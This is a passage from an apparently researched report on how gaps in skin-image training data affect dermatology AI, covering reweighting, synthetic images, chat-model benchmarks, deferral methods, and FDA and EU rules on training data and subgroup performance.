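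Federated learning might not repair the gaps, because its averaging formula counts each site in proportion to its number of images. Suppose a hospital in Basel has 9,000 images and a clinic in Conakry has 1,000, and that after a round of training one of the model's weights is 2.0 in Basel and 3.0 in Conakry. The average is 2.1, only a tenth of the way from Basel's value to Conakry's. The coordinator could count both sites equally, but then the shared model would depend heavily on chance features of the clinic's 1,000 images.

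Federated learning also makes bad data harder to find, because nobody can compare images across hospitals to catch duplicates, conflicting labels or a scanner used mostly for patients with one diagnosis. It doesn't fully protect privacy either. Researchers have shown that someone who sees a hospital's model updates can sometimes reconstruct training images from them. A clinic also needs labelled images and suitable computers to take part, which rules out many of the places with the largest gaps in data.

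### Giving rare images more weight

Developers can make a network pay more attention to the few images they have of a group. In the ordinary loss, every image counts equally. In a weighted loss, image *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ:

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ ℓᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that image. A common choice is *w*ᵢ = *N* / (*G* × *n*_g), with *N* images in all, *G* groups and *n*_g images in the group that image *i* belongs to.

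For a dataset of 950 images of light skin and 50 of dark skin, the weights are 0.53 and 10. If the average loss is 0.2 on light skin and 1.0 on dark skin, the ordinary loss is 0.24, and the network could do badly on dark skin without raising it much. The weighted loss is 0.60 because each group counts for half, so improving on dark skin now lowers the loss much more.

But the network still has only 50 pictures of dark skin to learn from. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size,

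*n*_eff = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

which is 190 here. If losses vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is as noisy as one from 190 equally weighted images, although the developer has 1,000. A wrong label on one dark-skin image does as much damage as 19 on light-skin images.

If five of the 50 images show melanomas, the weighting has much the same effect as copying each of them 19 times. The network may memorise those five, including a wristband in one of them, and it learns nothing about a sixth melanoma that looks different. If the set has no image of Kaposi sarcoma on dark skin, weighting cannot add one. Weights also have little effect once a network has memorised its training images, because ten times a loss of almost zero is still almost zero.

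Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, weight each training image by its own skin tone distribution instead of sorting patients into a few skin types. They mask the hair and the lesion in each dermoscopic image, calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), an indicator of skin tone, for every remaining pixel, and measure how far the resulting distribution is from the training set's median distribution. An image gets more weight when few others lie at a similar distance. In tests with three network designs, they found that this worked better than weighting by skin type.

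The method has two likely weaknesses. The distance has no direction, so an unusually pale patient and an unusually dark one can get the same weight. Dim light also lowers the angle, so a badly lit picture of light skin can look rare and get a high weight. This should matter less for dermoscopic images, because the dermatoscope has its own light source.

Other fairness training penalises the network for differences between groups. Yang and colleagues found with chest X-rays that this can close a gap on familiar data but not at a new hospital. The later version of their study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, also covers other kinds of medical image. For skin images, three such methods did not close a gap when applied only to the old training data, but fine-tuning on a few hundred DDI images did.

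### Generating the missing pictures

Diffusion models, which also power popular image generators, can produce artificial pictures of a chosen disease on a chosen skin tone. Developers train one by adding random noise to real pictures. If *x*₀ is the original and ε the noise, the spoiled picture is

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε

where *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises. The network receives *x*ₜ, *t* and a description *c*, such as "melanoma, type VI", and has to estimate the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and ε. To make a new picture, the developer starts with pure noise, chooses *c* and has the network remove a little of the noise at a time.

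Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained such a generator on skin photographs and generated equal numbers of pictures for each group, keeping each disease as common as before. They then trained a classifier on the real and artificial pictures together. In their hardest test, the real training data had at most 100 cases from one sex. Adding artificial pictures raised sensitivity for three skin cancers by 27.3% on new cases from the same American source and by 63.5% on Australian images. These seem to be relative gains, so a rise of 63.5% would raise sensitivity from 30% to 49%, for example.

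The Australian result is a limited test of the method on unfamiliar patients. The generator had trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source, and the sex that was scarce in training was more common in the Australian test set, so any improvement for that sex had a larger effect on the overall result. But the method also helped on chest X-rays from a source not used to train the generator, where the average AUC rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. Ktena and colleagues advise using artificial images only alongside further collection of real ones, and found that real images mattered more for skin than for the other two image types they studied.

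In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, Carrión and Norouzi (2026) made more than 266,000 artificial images from DDI's 656 photographs. They erased lesions from some photographs and filled in healthy skin, pasted real lesions onto other people's skin, and fine-tuned an image generator for diseases with at least ten examples. The table shows how accurately classifiers told malignant from benign lesions in real DDI images.

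| Training images | All | Light skin | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 82.4% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Healthy skin and pasted lesions | 81.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| Generated lesions | 84.7% | 86.3% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| All artificial images | 86.4% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Training on all the artificial images and then on the real ones raised overall accuracy to 90.9%, a substantial gain over the 74% that would come from calling every lesion benign.

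With artificial images alone, the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 15 points to 5, but accuracy on dark skin fell by 3.7 points. That is only one or two images in each round of testing, so the drop may be chance. The experiment shows that artificial images can help when a dataset is small. Because DDI has about as many pictures of dark skin as of light skin, the experiment provides little evidence on whether artificial images can make up for missing pictures of dark skin.

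The results were also uneven on other data. When the team trained on DDI and tested on Fitzpatrick17k images that experts had verified, artificial images raised accuracy from 60.5% to 74.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 43 images, though the paper gives 55. With 43, the gain would be six images, none of them showing dark skin. When the team trained on Fitzpatrick17k and tested on DDI, artificial images lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 74.3%.

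Other studies from 2026 report large improvements that are hard to translate into better diagnosis. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 95.9% gain in fairness for skin images, based on four measures of the differences between groups. One of these, demographic parity, is met when a classifier returns positive results equally often in every group, which is the wrong aim if a disease is more common in one of them. In a blinded comparison, experts judged that a generated skin image matched the disease better than a real one 85% of the time. The generator may be producing textbook cases, whereas a classifier also needs to be trained on atypical ones.

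*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, 2026) describes generating 808 dermoscopic images from 1,407 real ones of dark skin, and reports a classifier with 92.14% accuracy. The test set included artificial images. The classifier separated melanomas and moles, as a single group, from all other lesions, so its accuracy does not measure whether it can tell a melanoma from a mole. On the original data, labelling every lesion "other" would give 82% accuracy.

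### What a generator can't know

An image generator trained on pictures of eczema on light skin and moles on dark skin can combine the two to produce a picture of eczema on dark skin. But eczema looks different on dark skin, so the generator may put pink patches on brown skin, and a classifier trained on such pictures would learn the wrong sign. Gottfrois and colleagues object to artificial images for this reason, and give the example of a generated melanoma on very dark skin with bright redness and a pale border that would not occur in a patient.

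*AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images*, by Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues, describes a project at a hospital in Bologna that ran into this limit. The team had 8,000 photographs of 273 children with nine diseases. The photographs showed darker skin for only three of the diseases, so the team generated images for those three. Each of the six sets used to train the generator had 14 to 29 image crops, from a few children.

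Many such projects start from a general image generator already trained on a vast number of pictures from the web, which may have included the missing combination. A 2025 study by Joerg and colleagues suggests that such generators have learned skin conditions poorly. *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color*, in Patient Care Online, reports that the team used four generators to make 4,000 pictures of people with 20 common skin conditions. Only 10.2% of the pictures showed dark skin. Two dermatology residents, who did not know which condition each picture was meant to show, rated a sample of 200 and judged 15% of them accurate.

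Adobe Firefly came closest to the American population's mix of skin tones, with dark skin in 38.1% of its pictures, but fewer than 1% of its pictures were diagnostically accurate. The pictures date from mid-2024, the prompt did not mention skin tone, and nobody had fine-tuned the generators on medical images, so the study is weak evidence about newer or specialised ones. The low accuracy is still a reason for a dermatologist to check generated images before anyone trains a model on them.

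### Do larger models make the gaps matter less?

General chat models have learned from far more pictures than any skin archive holds, so they might make up for its gaps. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two of the strongest models of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 biopsied lesions from MILK10k. He gave the models a close-up and a dermoscopic image of each lesion, and they had to choose among six diagnoses or answer "unsure". He compared them with Inception v3, a small network design from 2015, which he had fine-tuned for about 20 minutes on 68,011 images from the ISIC archive.

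| Biopsy result | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All correct | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

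The small network led by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so chance probably doesn't explain the lead. Its lead on melanoma alone could easily be due to chance.

The comparison favours the small network, because MILK10k is part of the ISIC archive. Lynch removed the test lesions, and every other picture of the same patients, from the training data. But the network could still have learned the cameras, habits and case mix of the clinics that supplied the test images. The chat models got no examples to learn from. A fairer test would use lesions from a clinic outside the archive and fine-tune a large model on the same 68,011 images.

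Counting correct diagnoses also doesn't show which mistakes are dangerous. GPT-6 Astra misclassified 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinomas, an error that would still lead to treatment or a biopsy. The small network misclassified 17 melanomas, 14 of them as moles or seborrhoeic keratoses, which are both benign. Lynch set a separate threshold for which lesions the network would discharge, so a benign label wouldn't necessarily mean that the patient was sent home.

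Even so, general ability evidently doesn't yet replace training on relevant images. PanDerm, a large model trained on skin images, did much better than older networks in its test against physicians, so size probably helps when the training data are relevant. Lynch's results apply to those two chat models and may not hold for their successors. They also can't be applied to dark skin, because MILK10k has very few images of it.

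Chat models may compare better with dermatologists on rashes and other everyday complaints. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheaper models on 78 cases from SCIN, each already labelled by three dermatologists. It compared each dermatologist with the other two, then compared each model with the same pairs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, matched the pair's leading diagnosis 29.1% of the time, and the dermatologists did so 28.6% of the time. When any overlap between the lists of diagnoses counted as a match, the dermatologists scored 74.4% and the model 68.4%. SCIN has no biopsies, so these figures measure agreement with dermatologists, not correctness.

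GPT-4.1, an older model, did worse on harder cases. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, its first three answers included the right diagnosis for 42.25% of cases from the DermNet atlas but only 24.65% of hospital referrals. Adding the referring doctor's notes raised the figure for referrals to 38.93%, but the notes could also mislead the model. Even when the notes suggested no diagnosis, about a third of the answers that had been right from the pictures alone became wrong. Dermatologists who reviewed the reasoning of some of the study's smaller models traced most failures to features the models had missed or misread in the picture, a problem that better reasoning alone is unlikely to fix.

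### Letting the model decline to answer

A model that would be wrong about unfamiliar skin does less harm if it passes the case to a doctor. The simplest approach is to have it defer whenever its confidence is low, but confidence doesn't reliably show when a model is wrong. GPT-6 Astra was 95% confident that one of Lynch's melanomas was a basal cell carcinoma. Dolphin and Knowles asked their models to rate their confidence from one to five, and found that the ratings were too high and hardly related to how difficult the case was. They advise against using the ratings to decide which cases a doctor should see.

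Another approach ignores the answer and measures how unusual the picture is. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, take the list of features *f* that a network computes for an image and rebuild it from the main patterns of variation in the training set, which gives an approximation *f̂*. In its usual form, the score is

*R*² = 1 − ‖*f* − *f̂*‖² / ‖*f* − *f̄*‖²

where *f̄* is the average training image's features. A score near 1 means that the image resembles the training data. They set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary validation images fall below it, and used it to split 100 dermoscopic images of dark skin into familiar and unfamiliar ones.

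A model with such a threshold should defer more often for groups that its training set lacks, because their images tend to differ more from the training images. Studies that publish deferral rates by skin tone are hard to find, so the size of the difference is unknown. Suppose a hypothetical model defers on 5% of patients with light skin and 40% of patients with dark skin, and is right about 90% of the rest in both groups. Its accuracy looks equal, but 95 of every 100 light-skinned patients get an immediate answer, compared with 60 of every 100 dark-skinned patients. Attia and Mukherjee use their split so that a model isn't penalized for errors on images unlike its training data. That helps to locate the cause of an error, but a developer who reported only the score on images similar to the training data would hide the gap in coverage that caused the other errors.

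The test can also fail to flag a patient unlike those in the training data. It uses only the features that the network has learned to compute, and a network that has not learned to recognize melanoma on dark skin may compute nearly the same features for it as for an ordinary mole. The test then rates the image as familiar, and the model classifies the melanoma as benign.

Deferring a case helps only if someone is available who can read it more accurately than the model. In the DDI comparison, dermatologists judging from photographs also missed more cancers on dark skin, so a deferred patient may need an examination or a biopsy instead of a second reading of the same photograph. With the patient's permission, the hospital could add the photograph and the confirmed diagnosis to the next training set.

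## What do regulators and reporting standards require of the data?

Before a company can sell a diagnostic classifier, it has to convince a regulator, or in Europe usually a private testing body, that the product works. Companies have long had to test classifiers on suitable patients, but few rules covered the images used to train them. American and European lawmakers and regulators have begun to write rules for training images, but neither the US nor Europe has set a minimum performance for each group of patients.

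### How the FDA authorises skin devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval, the most demanding review. Most imaging software is in class II and goes through an easier review called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. If no similar product exists and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category that later products can join.

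The first two skin cancer devices, MelaFind and Nevisense, went through premarket approval. According to *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device*, MelaFind left the market partly because its specificity was only 10%. Nevisense, which measures how skin conducts electricity, has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34%.

In March 2026 the FDA moved such devices to class II, in an order published as the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026). The order covers software that gives dermatologists, or other doctors trained in skin cancer, a second opinion on a lesion they already find suspicious. Makers can now use the 510(k) route, but they have to meet these conditions on data:

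- The device must flag at least 90% of lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanomas, or the maker must justify a lower figure on clinical grounds.
- Doctors must be more accurate with the device than without it.
- The test must include a representative range of ages, body sites and skin types, with results for each relevant subgroup.
- The maker must justify its reference standard and its choice of benign lesions that resemble cancer.
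- The label must describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm, and name any group for whom the device is untested or may work less well.

The 90% threshold applies to all patients together, so a device could meet it while missing many melanomas on dark skin, as long as the maker disclosed the subgroup results. One commenter wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%, but the FDA did not adopt that wording. By Wilson's formula, a device that caught 95% of melanomas would have to be tested on about 140 of them to meet that stricter standard.

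### DermaSensor

The FDA authorised DermaSensor through the De Novo route in January 2024, for use by doctors who are not dermatologists. The doctor touches a probe to a suspicious lesion on a patient aged 40 or over. The device shines white light into the skin and measures the light that scatters back, rather than taking a photograph. An algorithm analyses this light at 47 wavelengths and returns "Monitor" or "Investigate Further".

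Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence for the DermaSensor device. In the main study, 30 primary-care doctors in the United States and Australia used the device on 1,579 lesions from 1,005 patients. Every lesion had a biopsy. The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers and severely abnormal moles, while the doctors flagged 83.0%. However, it cleared only 20.7% of the benign lesions, and the doctors cleared 54.2%. The FDA accepted the false alarms because a missed cancer is much more dangerous. It also estimated that doctors cautious enough to match the device's sensitivity would have cleared only 9.0% of the benign lesions.

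The 95.5% is an average over different diseases.

| Biopsy result | Flagged by DermaSensor | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 88 of 90 | 97.8% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 84 of 86 | 97.7% |
| Severely abnormal mole | 18 of 19 | 94.7% |
| Melanoma | 24 of 29 | 82.8% |
| All | 214 of 224 | 95.5% |

The device missed melanoma most often, though with 29 cases the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 64% to 94%.

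The summary also gives the patients' skin types, which many public summaries leave out.

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Training | Tuning | Main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–III | 643 (60%) | 315 (72%) | 729 (73%) |
| IV | 46 (4%) | 50 (11%) | 148 (15%) |
| V–VI | 11 (1%) | 70 (16%) | 128 (13%) |
| Unknown | 367 (34%) | 3 (1%) | 0 |

Of the main study's 1,005 patients, 976 described themselves as White and only seven as Black, although the study looks fairly diverse by Fitzpatrick type. At least 99 of the 128 patients with types V and VI must have been White. Some may have been Hispanic people with brown skin, but many may just have been people who tan easily, because the study defined the types by how skin burns and tans. A regulator that asks only for Fitzpatrick types may learn little about how a device works on dark skin.

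The study had 12 melanomas (including severely abnormal moles) in skin types IV to VI. The device flagged ten and the doctors eight. The FDA took this as a sign that the device was safer than the doctors alone, but the difference is only two lesions, and the 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity runs from 55% to 95%. The study also excluded palms, soles and nails, which matters more for dark skin.

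The FDA dealt with the gap through disclosure and a follow-up study. The device's listed limitations include the shortage of melanoma data for skin types IV to VI and a recommendation that doctors base referral of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on their own concern. Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* reports that the maker must also test the device further after launch, in patients from demographic groups representative of the American population.

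### Public summaries and planned updates

Few public summaries are as detailed as DermaSensor's. Wu and colleagues (2021) read the summaries for 130 FDA-authorised AI devices and found that only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined 692 summaries and found that 3.6% included patients' race or ethnicity and about 18% included their age. Companies may have given the FDA more information than it published, but a hospital choosing a product sees only the public version.

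In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft recommends that makers describe where their training and test data came from, keep the two sets independent and report results by subgroup. It also includes a sample "model card", a short public description of a model and its data. The FDA also expects makers to look for bias early and to monitor performance after launch, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*. However, FDA guidance does not bind companies, and an FDA agenda put the final version on its lower-priority list.

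Under the March 2026 order, a maker that adds training images or changes a threshold would probably need to submit a new 510(k) application. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes in advance what it will change and how it will test the result. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the FDA accepts a plan to retrain on more pictures of dark skin, the maker can release the new version without another application, provided it follows the plan. The plans don't allow a model to keep learning unsupervised from each new patient, and none of the skin devices in the order does this.

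### Two European laws

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, a notified body (usually a private company approved by a government) must check the maker's evidence. The regulation requires clinical evidence suited to the intended patients, but it has no detailed rules on training data.

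Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess, to document where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they assumed the data measure. Makers must also look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and identify gaps in the data. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the intended use. The article does not define "sufficiently", so technical standards and notified bodies will largely decide how well the data must represent different skin types.

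These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because the standards were late. Products already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption could discourage makers from retraining old models on better data, if retraining counts as a significant change.

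To check a model for bias against an ethnic group, a developer needs to know which patients belong to it, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. One provision that already applies, the new Article 4a, allows developers to use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if anonymous or artificial data would not do. EU data protection authorities had asked for that strict limit, according to National Law Review. Hospitals can also use the provision, for example to test a purchased model on their own patients.

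Article 4a will help developers audit for bias more than it will help them build datasets. A developer may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, so it can't publish them as a benchmark and may have to collect them again for the next version.

The duties due to apply in 2028 may still change. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers need not meet the same duty twice. In December 2025 it also proposed revising device law to make it the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara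 votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The trade association MedTech Europe favours a single set of rules, because parallel ones add cost. TÜV-Verband, the German testing bodies' association, disagrees with part of the reform, warning in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members carry out such checks, so it has a commercial interest, as do the manufacturers.

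### What the voluntary standards ask for

Researchers have written more detailed standards than either regulator. Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues (2022) published CLEAR Derm, a 25-item checklist for papers on AI that reads skin images. It covers how researchers took and processed the images, what artefacts the images contain, how they assessed skin tone, who made each diagnosis and whether pathology confirmed the cancers. It also covers whether they tested the AI on images from other sources and on diseases outside the training set.

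STANDING Together, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024, covers all kinds of health datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries helped develop its 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for dataset creators, who should explain in plain language why the dataset exists, who is in it, who is missing and why, how they recorded traits such as ethnicity, and what errors they know of. The other 11 are for developers who use a dataset. They should identify the groups at risk of harm, test the model on each and report the results.

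Under both standards, dataset makers should describe gaps but need not fill them. SLICE-3D, for example, has no record of skin tone, but its makers could follow the STANDING Together advice on this point by saying so and explaining why. Developers would then at least know not to rely on the dataset for testing on dark skin.

Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) reviewed 70 dermatology AI studies from before CLEAR Derm and found that only 14 described patients' race or ethnicity for at least one dataset and only seven described skin tone. Studies that measure how much reporting has improved since then are hard to find. Journals could enforce CLEAR Derm by refusing papers without a completed checklist, but no one can make a company follow it for a product it never publishes a paper about.

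### Consumer apps

Phone app companies publish little information when nobody requires them to. A 2026 review by the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV) found 38 AI skin cancer apps. The counts below show how many published each kind of information, calculated from percentages reported in Dermatology Times.

| Information the app's maker published | Apps, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Extent of clinical validation | 12 |
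| Varied skin tones in the training data | 8 |
| Whether performance is similar across patient groups and devices | 5 |
| Monitoring after release | 3 |

Of the 17 apps that the EADV team added in its 2026 update, only one had any peer-reviewed evidence. The team relied mainly on app-store descriptions and websites because most developers did not answer its requests for documents, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026). Some developers may therefore have better data than they publish.

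The review also found that only 2% of the 420 dermatology apps reported a CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU requirements. Many of the 420 are textbooks or calculators that may not need one, so the other 98% aren't necessarily breaking the law. Few of the AI skin cancer apps reported certification, which is more worrying.

Such apps escape review partly because software counts as a medical device in Europe and the United States only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A developer can therefore call an app educational and add that it does not diagnose. Regulators can disregard that disclaimer if the app rates a mole's risk of cancer, but they first have to notice the app. Apps also escape review because app stores sell across borders. General chat models raise a similar problem because their makers don't sell them for diagnosis.

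In the United States, the FDA had not authorised any skin-diagnosis app for the general public when it issued its March 2026 order. Apps were on sale anyway, including the ten in the Northwestern test. The Federal Trade Commission can use consumer law to stop false claims about an app, but only after people have used it. In 2015 it acted against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective for claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could detect melanoma.

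### Minimum performance or disclosure?

The FDA's outside advisers discussed the skin devices in July 2022. Most thought there was too little information to set adequate rules for class II, and several wanted the devices tested in real use. They said makers should study every skin type, with some flexibility where skin cancer is rare. The agency also heard from more than 50 commenters, mostly medical professionals. Some argued that the devices should work on skin types IV to VI, while others preferred to phase in skin types or rely on label warnings.

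The case for a minimum is that a device's failures on dark skin should be found before patients with dark skin rely on it. A sensitivity that could be as low as 55% would not be acceptable for the whole population, so it is hard to see why it should be acceptable for part of it. A firm requirement would also give companies a reason to pay for the missing data, which a warning label does not.

The main objection is that this would take too many patients. DermaSensor's study enrolled 1,005 people and found 12 melanomas or severely abnormal moles on skin types IV to VI. To find the 138 needed for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, a study with the same mix of patients would have to enroll about 11,600 people. Small companies might give up, or apply for approval on light skin only. Patients with dark skin would then have no device, and they would be worse off if it would have helped their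 doctors.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cancers because benign lesions are common, so regulators could set a minimum specificity for each skin-type group now and a minimum sensitivity once makers or hospitals have pooled enough cancers. In DermaSensor's melanoma analysis, for example, the device cleared 85 of 321 benign lesions on skin types IV to VI (26%) and 131 of 592 on types I to III (22%), so its false-alarm rate was no higher on the darker types. Regulators could also allow sale but require a specialist to check cases from groups with too little data, as NICE did for DERM.

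The FDA chose disclosure and monitoring. Its order requires data collected after a device's release unless the agency decides that the earlier evidence is enough. When it requires a study, it expects the maker to enrol half the patients within two years and all of them within three. That timetable is reasonable for common cancers, but a three-year study of ordinary size would find few melanomas on dark skin. The value of this monitoring therefore depends heavily on how often the agency waives the study and whether it restricts a device whose maker falls behind schedule.

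Disclosure also works only if doctors can act on it. DermaSensor's advice for skin types IV to VI is to rely mainly on clinical concern, but 12 cases are too few to show whether doctors who follow that advice will miss more melanomas or fewer.
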